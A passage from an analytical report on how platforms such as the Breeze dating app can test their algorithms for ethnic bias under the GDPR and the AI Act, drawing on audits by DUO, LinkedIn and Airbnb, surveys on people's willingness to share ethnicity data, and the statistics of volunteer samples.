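The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without measuring anything itself, but those assumptions have some independent support. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite research by Potârcă and Mills, who found that online daters in Europe tend to prefer people of their own ethnicity, and that dark-skinned people were more likely to say they preferred light-skinned people than other ethnic groups outside their own. Popularity bias is also a well-known problem in recommender systems.

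This makes the suspicion plausible, but nobody has published figures showing that Breeze's algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users, or by how much. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think statistical analysis would be needed to establish a disadvantage in the legal sense.

Figures would also help separate users' preferences from the algorithm's contribution. Suppose users like 30% of the light-skinned profiles they see and 24% of the dark-skinned ones. An algorithm that showed profiles in proportion to these rates would reproduce the preference, showing the average light-skinned user 1.25 times as often as the average dark-skinned user. If it showed light-skinned users twice as often, it would amplify the preference, which the Institute does not allow. The Institute left it unclear whether an algorithm may reproduce the preference without amplifying it.

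The decision is advisory, so unlike a court judgment it does not legally bind Breeze. The Institute also did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal, because it did not examine whether the company had an objective justification. It considered this irrelevant to the questions Breeze had asked.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius outline a defence that Breeze could have made, and they think it could succeed. Helping people find suitable dates is plausibly a legitimate aim. The algorithm is an appropriate means if it produces more matches than random suggestions, which Breeze could probably demonstrate. The hardest part would be showing necessity, meaning that no feasible alternative served the same aim with less harm to dark-skinned users.

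Evidence made a difference in another of the Institute's cases. In a 2022 interim decision, the Institute held that software for supervising online exams could lead to indirect discrimination if it registered dark-skinned faces less well. The Free University in Amsterdam then proved that its software had not disadvantaged the student who complained any more than it did light-skinned students. The Institute ruled in the university's favour in October 2023, a month after the Breeze decision.

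In 2025, the Institute decided that Facebook had indirectly discriminated against women, after research found that it showed advertisements for jobs such as receptionist mainly to women and for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men. Gender is not special-category data, so Article 9 of the GDPR does not obstruct tests for gender bias the way it obstructs tests for ethnic bias.

Good figures alone would not have settled the Breeze case. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study the Institute commissioned, Weerts (2026) warns that quantitative measures can never replace a court's assessment of the context.

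### Whether consent would have given Breeze the data

Breeze could have asked its users for explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) of the GDPR and then for their ethnicity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this option "probably insufficient". Some users might refuse, for example to protect their privacy. Breeze would then have ethnicity data on only some of its users and could not test whether they were representative of the rest, so its conclusions might not hold for everyone.

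This objection concerns statistics, not the validity of consent. Breeze has 30,000 active users, which is a reasonable number to start from. If 20% answered and 10% of those belonged to a minority, Breeze would have data on 600 minority users, enough for a rough comparison. But these 600 might differ from the minority users who refused. For instance, people who rarely get a match might be especially keen to take part, or might already have left the app.

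Breeze could partly check whether the users who volunteer their ethnicity are representative. It has data on every user's age, gender and activity, and on how often it shows their profile, so it could compare volunteers with other users on these measures. It could not directly check whether minority users who refused had the same experience as those who answered. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius make an exception for self-reported data that provide a reliably representative sample.

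They also see an advantage in the obstacle, because a company with ethnicity data might adjust its algorithm until it scored well on one chosen measure of discrimination, without reducing the underlying harm. This risk is a weak reason to avoid testing, though it does justify caution in interpreting the results.

### Mutual recommendations

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze could instead reduce popularity bias, which requires no ethnicity data. One method comes from a 2011 paper by Pizzato and Silvestrini, who proposed making all recommendations mutual. Whenever an app shows Anna's profile to Bilal, it also shows Bilal's profile to Anna.

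If every active user receives five suggestions a day and all suggestions are mutual, every active user appears in five other people's suggestions. If suggestions were not mutual, a popular user might appear in 200 people's suggestions and an unpopular one in none. Because each user appears equally often, the average is the same for every ethnic group, so in this simple case the app achieves demographic parity in visibility without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

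Another proposal, by Xia and colleagues, is to prioritize users whose estimated chance of a match is low. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that further research is needed to establish whether such methods work for less popular users and reduce discrimination.

This caution is reasonable. Mutual recommendations equalise how often people appear, but not how often others like them. An algorithm could still show minority users mainly to people unlikely to be interested. The guarantee also weakens if some users receive fewer suggestions than others. If popular users appear less often, the average user may wait longer for a match, which could hurt the app's business.

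Some remedies don't involve changing the algorithm. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have discouraged some Muslims from joining. It now also lets users choose where to meet. It could ask dark-skinned people about other barriers, or direct more of its advertising at them. A more diverse user base would weaken the first of Breeze's four assumptions.

### What Breeze did afterwards

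In a September conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, Crul (2024) discussed the company's attempts to solve the problem. The abstract mentions expert feedback and an audit meant to comply with privacy law, but gives no results. Breeze does not appear to have published any since.

The company does publish an explanation of its recommender system. In the version that Breeze updated on 18 November 2026, several features are relevant to ethnic bias:

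- **Communities.** Users can join communities, some of which relate to a nationality, ethnicity or cultural background. The system counts how many communities two users share but ignores their names and categories, because these "could introduce biases we want to prevent". For one shared community, it does consider how often the user has liked its members. Breeze acknowledges that this can still reflect a user's own preferences.
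- **Photos.** The system now converts a profile's text and photos into a numerical representation and compares it with those of other profiles, including an average of the profiles the user has accepted.
- **Visibility.** If a user likes someone, Breeze guarantees to show that person the user's profile. But users with high match probabilities still appear relatively often, and new users mostly see profiles that are popular in general.

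The use of photos is a considerable change from 2023, when Breeze kept them away from the algorithm. That was part of the Institute's reason for ruling out direct discrimination. A numerical representation of someone's photos may well contain information about their skin colour, even if Breeze does not look for it. If a user has mostly accepted light-skinned people, the comparison with previously accepted profiles could favour more of them. Breeze needs ethnicity data to find out whether this happens.

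The guarantee about likes is a limited form of mutual recommendation because it applies only after one user has seen and liked another. It does not ensure that anyone sees an unpopular user's profile.

### What Article 4a changes for Breeze

When de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius published their paper, the AI Act offered dating apps no alternative to consent, but Article 4a now does, under strict conditions. Breeze's algorithm should count as an AI system because it learns from data. The 2023 decision also gives the company a good argument that the bias it is looking for could lead to prohibited discrimination.

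Breeze would still have to show that the processing was strictly necessary. A regulator might ask why it had not first tried mutual recommendations, which are less intrusive. The company could reply that changing the algorithm can correct bias but does not reveal how much there was or whether any remains.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection to consent still applies almost unchanged, because many users may ignore a voluntary question whichever legal basis Breeze relies on.

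### Three audits that had group data

Three other organisations, the Dutch student grants agency DUO, the professional network LinkedIn and the rental platform Airbnb, each used a different data source to link outcomes to ethnicity or a proxy for it.

| | DUO | LinkedIn | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group data | Official records of where students and their parents were born | Members' own answers, combined with estimates | Race as an outside partner perceived it from names and photos |
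| Role of consent | None | Members choose whether to answer | None, but users could opt out |
| Coverage | All grant recipients in two years, and smaller groups in others | Members in the United States, few of whom supplied answers | Users in the United States who had not opted out |

The GDPR did not apply to these American tests by LinkedIn and Airbnb, so a European platform would have to adapt their methods somewhat before using them.

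### DUO and the national statistics office

Journalists first drew attention to DUO's risk score for student grants, which led the government to apologise and pay compensation. Before the statistics office helped, the evidence on students' backgrounds was weak. It relied entirely on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

On 6 May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied aggregated figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) presents the results. It classifies students as having a migration background if they or a parent were born outside the Netherlands, and it separates European from non-European backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands provided figures only for groups of more than ten people and rounded them to the nearest ten.

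Nobody had to ask the students for consent, so refusals could not distort the figures as they could in a volunteer sample. The main results are based on data for 2014, which covered 248,650 students.

The auditors could also follow the students through each stage of the process. Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European migration background were:

- 2.0 times as likely to receive a high risk classification from the algorithm;
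- 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for a home visit after DUO staff had made their selection; and
- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse of the grant.

A test of the algorithm alone would therefore have missed much of the problem. Even among students the algorithm had classified as high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background for checks 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudices had caused this, and points out that work instructions can also have such an effect, for example by excluding student houses from home visits.

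Algorithm Audit could not determine whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often than other students. DUO had checked them more, so it had found more misuse among them, and the random sample that could have corrected for this was too small. A platform has the same problem if it compares error rates using outcomes that its own algorithm has influenced.

The audit took place while the GDPR was in force, so a Dutch public body could clearly repeat it. A private platform would struggle to, even if the statistics office agreed to help, because matching users to population records requires accurate names, birth dates or addresses. A dating app may know only a first name and an approximate location.

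### Voluntary self-identification at LinkedIn

LinkedIn invites members in the United States to state their race or ethnicity. Of the three examples, this is the closest to explicit consent, because members provide the information themselves and can decline to do so.

Too few LinkedIn members have reported their race or ethnicity for the company to rely on their answers alone. In *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues combine this sparse self-reported data with a statistical method that estimates race from surnames and places of residence, and add cryptographic protection. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has also looked to an encrypted survey as a technical solution.

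The estimation method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from American census figures on the racial composition of people with a particular surname. It then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a member lives in an area that is home to 2% of all Black residents of the country and 1% of all White residents. The two products are 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 57% and 43%. An auditor can use these probabilities to compare groups without assigning each member to one.

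LinkedIn has published much more about this method than about its results for particular ethnic groups. Its experience is still informative because LinkedIn is one of the world's largest platforms, and after asking for volunteers it concluded that it also needed estimates.

A European job site could ask the same voluntary question about ethnicity if its users' consent was valid. Estimating users' ethnicity would be harder, even if Article 4a permitted it, because most EU countries do not publish the census tables of surnames by ethnicity that the American method uses.

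### Perceived race at Airbnb

Airbnb hosts can see a guest's first name and may see a photo. In a 2017 field experiment by Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, hosts were 16% less likely to accept requests from invented guests with distinctively African American names than identical requests from invented guests with distinctively White names. The experiment needed no data on real guests' ethnicity, because the researchers had chosen the names themselves.

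In 2020, Airbnb began to measure the outcomes of real guests in the United States, working with the civil rights organisation Color Of Change. It did not ask users for their race. An outside research partner looked at first names and profile photos and recorded the race it thought other people would perceive. Basu, Berman and colleagues describe the procedure in *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2020), including how it was meant to prevent Airbnb from linking a perceived race to an individual account.

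Airbnb reported in 2022 that guests perceived as White had succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book in the previous year, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. The gap was 2.7 percentage points, but guests perceived as Black failed nearly one and a half times as often, in 8.6% of attempts compared with 5.9%.

Airbnb's opt-out covered many more users than a voluntary question would have, because users who ignored the notice stayed in the study. The GDPR does not accept silence as consent, so a platform subject to it could not rely on consent to repeat the project.

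Article 4a would not fit Airbnb's project well either. It permits tests of AI systems, while Airbnb was largely measuring decisions by human hosts. A test of the platform's search ranking would fit better, but the article's ban on passing data to other parties could prevent an independent partner from labelling the photos.

### Perceived, self-declared and registered origin

These audits measured slightly different things. DUO's auditors used countries of birth, LinkedIn asked members how they identify, and Airbnb recorded how others might see its guests. A student with a Belgian mother has a migration background in the Dutch figures, but a Black student whose parents were both born in Rotterdam does not. The Institute's decision on Breeze combined appearance and ancestry by referring to users with dark skin or a non-Dutch origin.

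Perceived ethnicity is often the better measure when people discriminate, because hosts and daters react to what they see. It can also matter for an algorithm that doesn't use photos. Breeze's system, for example, learned from likes that users gave after looking at photos.

A test that uses self-declared ethnicity may therefore underestimate this kind of bias. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 200 describe themselves as minority members. Other people perceive 150 of these 200 as minority members, along with 20 of the remaining 800. The algorithm favours 20% of the 170 users perceived as minority members and 30% of everyone else, a gap of 10 percentage points. By self-declared ethnicity, the rates are 22.5% and about 29.8%, a gap of only about 7 points.

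But perceived ethnicity has serious drawbacks. The people who assign it may disagree with each other, and their labels do not capture disadvantages linked to language, religion or neighbourhood that a photo does not reveal. Using perceived ethnicity also conflicts with the principle of self-identification, under which people describe their own ethnicity.

An app that relies on consent can avoid part of this problem by asking users how they think others usually perceive them, as employers in France may do. Their answers will not always match how other users see them. If the app also asks about self-declared ethnicity, it has to explain why it needs both answers, because each is additional special-category data.

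## What surveys show about willingness to share

Most Europeans say they would reveal their ethnicity to help fight discrimination. When organisations ask for this information, the share of people who provide it ranges from about 6% among LinkedIn's American members to more than 70% among people on a British welfare benefit. Surveys are therefore more useful for deciding how a platform should request the data than for predicting how many users will provide it.

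### How many people say they would share

The European Commission's *Discrimination in the European Union* (2023) surveyed 26,404 people across all 27 member states in April and May 2023. Of these, 66% were in favour of giving information about their ethnic origin or skin colour anonymously to help combat discrimination. Support was lower for giving information about religion (65%), health (62%) and sexual orientation (59%).

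A platform can't offer full anonymity, because a bias test has to link each answer to what happened to that user. Only 11% of respondents considered themselves part of any minority, including people with disabilities, so the 66% support mostly reflects the majority's views. The total would still have been 66% if that entire 11% had been opposed and 74% of everyone else had been in favor.

The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Demographic Data Study* surveyed 4,046 adults between 12 December 2022 and 3 January 2023 and weighted their answers to represent the adult population. It found that 65% said they would be comfortable sharing their "gender, ethnicity, or other demographic information" with a third party to help organisations check the fairness of their services, while 23% were neutral and 10% were uncomfortable.

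Only 36% were comfortable with an organisation predicting their characteristics from information it already held. This suggests that a platform should ask users for their ethnicity rather than estimate it.

The survey also found that 72% of respondents had provided demographic information when applying for a job, and 77% said they would not be concerned about doing so. British applicants are used to equality monitoring forms, so people in countries where such forms are rare may well be more wary.

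### Which requests people prefer

The British researchers also ran an experiment. They showed each respondent two scenarios side by side, asked which they preferred, and repeated this five times. The scenarios varied at random in the type of data, the purpose of the fairness check, the third party that collected the data, how identifiable the data were, and who controlled their use.

The researchers then calculated the average marginal component effect of each option. This is the change in the probability that people choose a scenario when one feature switches from a baseline option to another, averaged over all combinations of the other features:

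effect = P(chosen | option) − P(chosen | baseline).

The researchers assigned every feature at random, so scenarios with a statistics agency were otherwise similar, on average, to those with a large technology company. Replacing the company with the agency raised the probability that respondents chose a scenario by 13.1 percentage points. Respondents chose one scenario from each pair, so the average scenario was chosen half the time. Combined with the effects of all eight third parties, this implies that respondents chose roughly 41% of the scenarios with a technology company and 54% of those with a statistics agency.

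| Feature | Baseline | Effect of other options, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Third party | Large technology company | Statistics agency +13.1; university +12.4; regulator +10.9; consumer rights organisation +10.3; technology start-up +6.5 |
| Purpose | Car insurer checking its prices | Hospital checking a diagnostic tool +13.2; employer checking how it reviews CVs +5.8 |
| Control over use | The organisation running the check | Only the respondent +8.2; a group of ordinary citizens −3.3 |
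| Identifiability | Identifiable and shared with that organisation | De-identified and shared +7.7 |
| Type of data | Ethnicity | Age group +3.2; disability −5.1; socio-economic status −6.2; sexuality −9.7 |

The gaps between the most trusted third parties are small compared with the margin of error, so their order means little. People's preference for any of them over a large technology company is much more important.

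These effects do not show how many people would agree to a request. Respondents could not reject both scenarios, so they may have chosen one they would refuse in real life. They answered "don't know" 18% of the time, and the researchers left those answers out.

A second experiment compared ways of predicting people's characteristics. Using a photograph of someone's face was 25.7 points less popular than using their postcode, and using their full name was 7.8 points less popular. Airbnb's method of judging guests' race from names and photos would probably have been unpopular with these respondents.

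### What job seekers ranked and what they chose

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation much closer to that of a European job site. The researchers recruited 833 job seekers in European countries where the GDPR applies, through the paid survey platform Prolific. The first participants were mostly white, so the researchers recruited another 300 people who were not. They analysed 795 participants' answers, after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

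The researchers first explained how hiring algorithms can be biased and how multi-party computation can test them without revealing anyone's data. Participants had to pass a short comprehension test. They then completed five choice tasks, each offering two versions of a monitoring scheme and the option "none of these". The versions differed in seven features:

| Feature | Options | Influence on choices |
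|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, or a gift card for $1 or $5 | 23.6% |
| Who stores the data | Government, research centre, non-profit organisation or commercial company | 20.3% |
| Aim | Select the most qualified candidates, treat groups similarly, or treat similar individuals similarly | 19.2% |
| Privacy protection | Anonymisation and encryption, with or without splitting the data between organisations | 15.1% |
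| Data collected | Demographic data; the same plus hiring decisions; or both plus qualifications | 10.8% |
| Who monitors | Auditors and regulators, or companies that develop hiring systems | 6.0% |
| Use of the data | Evaluating hiring systems, or developing and evaluating them | 5.0% |

To calculate influence, the researchers estimated how much each participant valued every option. For each feature, they then divided the gap between the most and least valued options by the sum of the gaps for all seven features.

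When participants ranked the features directly, payment came last, with 7.8% of the total importance, although it had influenced choices more than any other feature. Privacy protection came first with 19.1%, followed by the type of data with 17.6%.

He and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to benefits once they can see exactly how a scheme would protect their data. The options offered may also explain part of the difference. Even the weaker privacy protection included encryption, so nobody had to give up all protection for money, and the results do not show that job seekers care little about privacy.

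Participants rated how acceptable each option was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Sharing data without payment scored 40, compared with 59 for a $1 gift card and 80 for $5. Since 40 is below the midpoint of 50, the average participant found unpaid sharing slightly unacceptable. But the participants take surveys for money and received €2 for this one, so a platform's ordinary users may be less interested in payment. Larger payments also make it harder to show that consent was freely given.

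Research centres received an average rating of 77 as the place to store the data, compared with 73 for non-profit organisations and 57 for commercial companies. Splitting the data between organisations raised the average rating for privacy protection from 76 to 86. An average rating of 77 does not mean that 77% of people would take part.

Both studies found that people would rather give their data to a university or another public-interest body than to a company. This is probably the most reliable finding for a platform to act on, because the studies used different methods in different countries. The finding is also a reason to rely on consent, since Article 4a does not let platforms pass ethnicity data to an independent university.

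### Why larger requests were more acceptable

Participants in the European study rated larger requests for data more highly than smaller ones. Collecting only demographic data scored 67, collecting hiring decisions as well scored 70, and collecting qualifications on top of both scored 75. Participants also preferred a scheme that used their data to develop and evaluate hiring systems (79) to one that used it only for evaluation (72). These results come from the ratings, in which participants judged each option separately, and not from the choice tasks.

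He and colleagues think participants may have felt that giving more data would contribute more to fairness. That is plausible, since demographic data alone can show who applied for a job but not whom the system rejected. Job seekers may also like being assessed on their qualifications. "Select the most qualified candidates" was the most acceptable of the three aims, scoring 79, against 74 for treating demographic groups similarly.

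A job site therefore has little reason to be vague about linking ethnicity to search results. Explaining the link may even encourage people to take part, though data minimisation still limits what the site may collect.

### Response rates to real ethnicity questions

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are on a low income or out of work. Claimants receive an optional equality questionnaire when they apply. According to Timms's *Universal Credit* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, 75% to 80% of those prompted have completed it each week since March 2025. Over 70% of all claimants had given a valid response to the ethnicity questions. "Prefer not to say" counts as a valid response to the questionnaire, so the share who stated their ethnicity may be lower.

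LinkedIn's figure is far lower. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has race or ethnicity data from a voluntary survey for only about 6% of its US members.

The two rates aren't directly comparable. The 75% to 80% is a share of people who received a prompt, whereas the 6% is a share of all American members, many of whom may never have noticed the survey. Unlike dating app members, the British claimants are waiting for a benefit payment and have the questionnaire on their to-do list for 40 days, so some may assume that they have to complete it.

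If 6% of Breeze's 30,000 active users answered and a tenth of those belonged to a minority, the app would have data on 180 minority users, compared with 2,100 if 70% answered.

### Why stated comfort overstates participation

The best way to check a survey about willingness to share data is to later ask the same people to actually share it. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) did this in Hungary in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*. In May 2022, members of an online panel rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to share their social media data in various hypothetical studies. Nine months later, the researchers invited 769 of them to take part in a real study of this kind.

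Sixty-two percent consented, but only 21% then shared their data. Only about 35% of people who had given the highest possible score for willingness shared their data, compared with about 8% of those who had given a score of zero.

Much of this gap came from the effort involved. Participants had to download files from Facebook and Google, upload them to another website and complete a long questionnaire. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues note in *Can't get enough data?* (2025) that typically no more than 25% of respondents provide such files when researchers ask for them at the end of a survey. Answering a question about ethnicity takes seconds, so the 62% who consented may be a better comparison for a platform than the 21% who finished.

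But effort can't explain why 38% of those invited never consented. Other explanations apply to ethnicity questions too:

- Some people give the answer they think sounds best, and it sounds good to say that one would help fight discrimination.
- A real request contains details that a short survey question leaves out. The platform has to name itself, describe the risks and say what it will do with the data.
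- People who answer surveys have already shown that they are willing to answer questions from strangers. Many of a platform's users would ignore both the survey and the request.

An American experiment seems to suggest the opposite. For *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), Berke, Mahari and colleagues asked 6,325 people to share their Amazon purchase histories, and 79.4% did. The researchers paid everyone for taking part, whether or not they shared, and offered some a bonus of up to $0.50 for sharing.

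The people who refused were then asked whether they would have agreed for a bonus. Real bonuses increased sharing more than six times as much as these answers implied. A survey can therefore underestimate the effect of payment, although people who have just refused may be reluctant to admit that money would change their minds.

The 79.4% is also limited evidence of general willingness to share, because everyone in the experiment had already agreed to download their purchase history. Of the 14,010 people who were eligible and interested in an earlier screening survey, about 5,000 (36%) eventually shared their data. Some of the others may never have had the chance, because Amazon closed the download page before the study was complete.

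People in the experiment were also more likely to agree to share their data when they could see exactly what they would be sharing. Those who saw their data and were offered $0.20 shared about as often as those offered $0.50 without seeing it. Showing users the search positions a platform wants to link to their ethnicity may therefore be a cheap way to increase participation.

### Differences between ethnic groups

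The evidence doesn't consistently show that minority users are much less willing than others to take part in bias tests. Such a gap would be a serious problem, because there are fewer minority users and a test therefore depends particularly on their answers.

In the European study, non-white job seekers were more accepting of several less protective arrangements than white job seekers were. Basic anonymisation and encryption scored 80 among non-white participants and 74 among white ones. Storage by a commercial company scored 61 and 54 respectively. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that disadvantaged groups prioritise fairness over privacy.

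The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that preferences did not vary by respondents' ethnicity in either of its experiments. But a representative British sample of 4,046 people probably includes only a few hundred from ethnic minorities, so the researchers could have missed small differences.

Berke and colleagues observed real decisions and found that Asian participants were less likely to share their purchase history than comparable white participants. Their odds of sharing were 0.57 times as high. If 80% of the white participants shared, for example, about 70% of the Asian participants would. Black participants were about as likely to share as white ones.

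"Non-white" is too broad a category to establish how willing a European platform's users are to share their ethnicity. It combines groups that may differ in their willingness, and it probably leaves out many people whose ethnic origin puts them at a disadvantage, such as some people of Turkish or Polish descent. A platform would learn more from a small pilot among its own users.

Surveys can also miss differences that appear only when people have to act. In Hungary, education predicted whether people shared their data, but not how willing they said they were to share it. Fewer than 10% of the least educated shared their data, compared with more than 30% of university graduates. The difficulty of the task may explain much of this gap, so an ethnicity question should at least be short and easy to understand.

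### Why willingness does not prove free consent

The job seekers in the European study were answering researchers and had no job at stake, so they did not face the pressure that can make an applicant's consent invalid. The results show which schemes they find acceptable, but not whether they could refuse an employer who asked for their data.

A high response rate may result from pressure, so it doesn't prove that consent is free. An employer could look for signs of pressure by asking a random half of its applicants for ethnicity data before the hiring decision and the other half afterwards. If 80% agreed before and only 55% afterwards, pressure might explain some of the difference, although rejected applicants may also have lost interest.

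The GDPR requires each user's consent to be freely given, whatever the majority thinks. In the British survey, 10% of respondents were uncomfortable with sharing demographic data for fairness checks. On a job site with a million users, that would be 100,000 people. Their discomfort is not an obstacle if they can easily refuse, but the site can't use other users' comfort to justify pressuring them.

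Surveys have a legal use before a platform asks for consent. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires controllers, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives when they assess the impact of high-risk processing. A platform could ask a sample of users which organisation they would trust with their ethnicity data, and choose that organisation before collecting any.

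## What a sample of volunteers can prove about bias

A platform that relies on consent can test its algorithm only on volunteers, the users who agree to state their ethnicity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that the platform cannot test whether these users represent the rest. The objection is serious, but volunteers can differ from other users in many ways and still give a correct comparison between ethnic groups. The comparison goes wrong if the algorithm's treatment of people is linked to whether they volunteer, and the link is stronger in one group than in another.

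### How consent changes the observed rate

Suppose that a share p of an ethnic group gets a favourable outcome, such as a place at the top of the page. Of these favoured members, a share r₁ agree to state their ethnicity. Of the unfavoured members, a share r₀ agree. As fractions of the whole group, favoured volunteers make up r₁p and unfavoured volunteers r₀(1 − p), so the platform observes

observed rate = r₁p / (r₁p + r₀(1 − p)).

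If r₁ and r₀ are equal, they cancel out and the observed rate is p, whether 90% of the group answers or 2%.

The effect of unequal consent is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of favoured members for each unfavoured one. A rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Dividing favoured volunteers by unfavoured volunteers gives

observed odds = r₁p / (r₀(1 − p)) = (r₁/r₀) × true odds.

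If group members who received a favourable decision are half as likely to volunteer as those who did not, a true favourable rate of 20% appears as about 11% in the sample, because the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125.

### When the comparison between groups is still correct

A bias test compares groups, and one way to do this is to divide the minority's odds by the majority's. This odds ratio is 1 if both groups have the same rate. Applying the formula above to each group gives

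observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (minority's r₁/r₀) / (majority's r₁/r₀).

Jiang and Ding (2016) prove this relation, which was already well known in epidemiology, in *The Directions of Selection Bias*. The odds ratio is distorted only if r₁/r₀ differs between the groups. Low participation alone does not bias it, so the 6% of American members who answered LinkedIn's survey could in principle give a correct comparison. The odds ratio is also unaffected if minority users are half as willing to answer as majority users, as long as this is equally true of favoured and unfavoured people.

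If unfavoured users are twice as likely to answer as favoured users in both groups, the odds ratio is still correct, but the gap in percentage points is not. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other are favoured, the sample would show 11.1% and 5.3%, so a gap of 10 points would look like one of about 6. Equal rates would still look equal, so this pattern can't create a gap or completely hide one.

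If consent depends only on ethnicity, r₁ equals r₀ within each group and every group's success rate is correct. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring recruitment systems with volunteered data, is therefore too pessimistic about comparing success rates when it describes a decision to answer that depends directly on the protected characteristic as the most challenging case.

Differences between groups in willingness to answer distort measures that use a group's share of the total. Suppose minority users make up 20% of a platform's users and 11% of those at the top of the page. If they are half as willing to answer as majority users, they make up 11% of all volunteers and 6% of the volunteers at the top. The gap between the two shares then appears to be 5 percentage points instead of 9, although each group's success rate, the proportion of its members who reach the top,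 is still correct among volunteers. A platform that relies on volunteers should therefore compare the groups' success rates.

### A false alarm and a hidden gap

Two examples, each with 8,000 majority users and 2,000 minority users, show how badly the comparison can go wrong. In both, 20% of the majority are favoured, and whether they consent is unrelated to their outcomes.

| | False alarm | Hidden gap |
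|---|---|---|
| Minority users: favoured / all | 400 / 2,000 (20%) | 200 / 2,000 (10%) |
| Consent among favoured minority users | 20% | 40% |
| Consent among unfavoured minority users | 40% | 18% |
| Minority volunteers: favoured / all | 80 / 720 (11.1%) | 80 / 404 (19.8%) |
| Majority's true and observed rate | 20% | 20% |

A sample of volunteers can show a gap that doesn't exist. This happens if the algorithm treats both groups equally, but minority users who do badly are more willing to disclose their ethnicity, perhaps because they suspect discrimination. A sample can also hide a real gap. If minority users do half as well as the majority, but many of those who do badly ignore the request, perhaps because they have almost stopped using the platform, the two groups can look the same.

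Equal response rates would not rule out either error. In the false alarm example, 36% of minority users answer. If 36% of majority users also answered, the platform might wrongly conclude that refusals had not affected the test.

### Whether outcomes are likely to affect consent

Job candidates cannot see where they appear in employers' searches, so few could deliberately base their decision to take part on that. But they notice whether employers contact them, and people who get results probably log in more often and see more requests to take part. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* (Aigner, Grittner and Becher, 2018) explains that, in medical research, problems arise when whatever makes people take part is linked to both things being compared. Here, those are ethnicity and outcomes.

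The risk of bias also depends on when people volunteer. *Are risk estimates biased in follow-up studies of psychosocial factors* notes that researchers have considered the risk low in studies that recruit people before observing them, because nobody can decide whether to take part based on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A platform could similarly ask new users for their ethnicity and then measure the next six months of search results. Some risk remains, since the traits that make people volunteer may also affect their outcomes.

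For recruitment, this conflicts with the advice to ask applicants only after the employer has filled the job. By then applicants know the result, and rejected applicants may be especially keen to answer, or less willing because they are tired of the employer. The procedure in *Co-designing for Compliance* has this weakness because candidates consent after learning the outcome.

A platform can sometimes work out the direction of the error without knowing the consent rates. Suppose that belonging to the minority and being unfavoured each make people more willing to answer, and that neither effect strengthens the other. Jiang and Ding's results imply that the observed odds ratio then understates the minority's disadvantage. For example, consent might be 10% among favoured majority users, 20% among unfavoured majority users and favoured minority users, and 30% among unfavoured minority users.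 If the true rates of favourable outcomes were 20% for the majority and 10% for the minority, they would appear as 11.1% and 6.9%. A platform that found a gap under these conditions could be fairly confident that the true gap, measured in odds, was at least as large. The rule does not cover cases where unfavoured minority users are keener to answer than the two separate effects would explain, which is the pattern most likely to cause a false alarm.

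### Evidence on the size of the distortion

*Are risk estimates biased in follow-up studies of psychosocial factors* describes earlier findings in medical research as generally reassuring, since estimates from participants usually differed little from those for everyone. It also warns against generalising, because people may decline to take part for different reasons in different settings.

When data are missing, comparisons between groups may be more accurate than the rates themselves. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity* tested this for American COVID-19 records, using a population whose true figures were available. Leaving out cases with no recorded race badly distorted the groups' infection rates. The ratios between groups were closer to the truth, but still ranged from 33% too low to 9% too high. Race can be missing from a medical record because nobody asked, so these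 figures are only a rough guide to what happens when people refuse to give it.

Research on algorithms offers less direct evidence. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, finds a "striking lack" of studies on how to ensure fairness with incomplete demographic data. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) includes a model in which people's likelihood of reporting their group depends on their characteristics, outcome and group. The model therefore allows for the problem in the two examples.

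Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid some or all of the race and sex labels in American census data. The audit then recommended a different method of reducing bias in 37% of comparisons. But rerunning it with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled rows, changed the recommendation in 54%. Auditors should therefore measure how much their results vary between runs with complete labels before blaming missing answers. The experiment does not settle the objection to volunteers, because Tomar used the complete labels to measure the gaps between groups.

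### How many users a platform has to ask

Even a representative sample can be too small to reveal a gap between groups. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if one exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power and at most a 5% probability of finding a gap where none exists.

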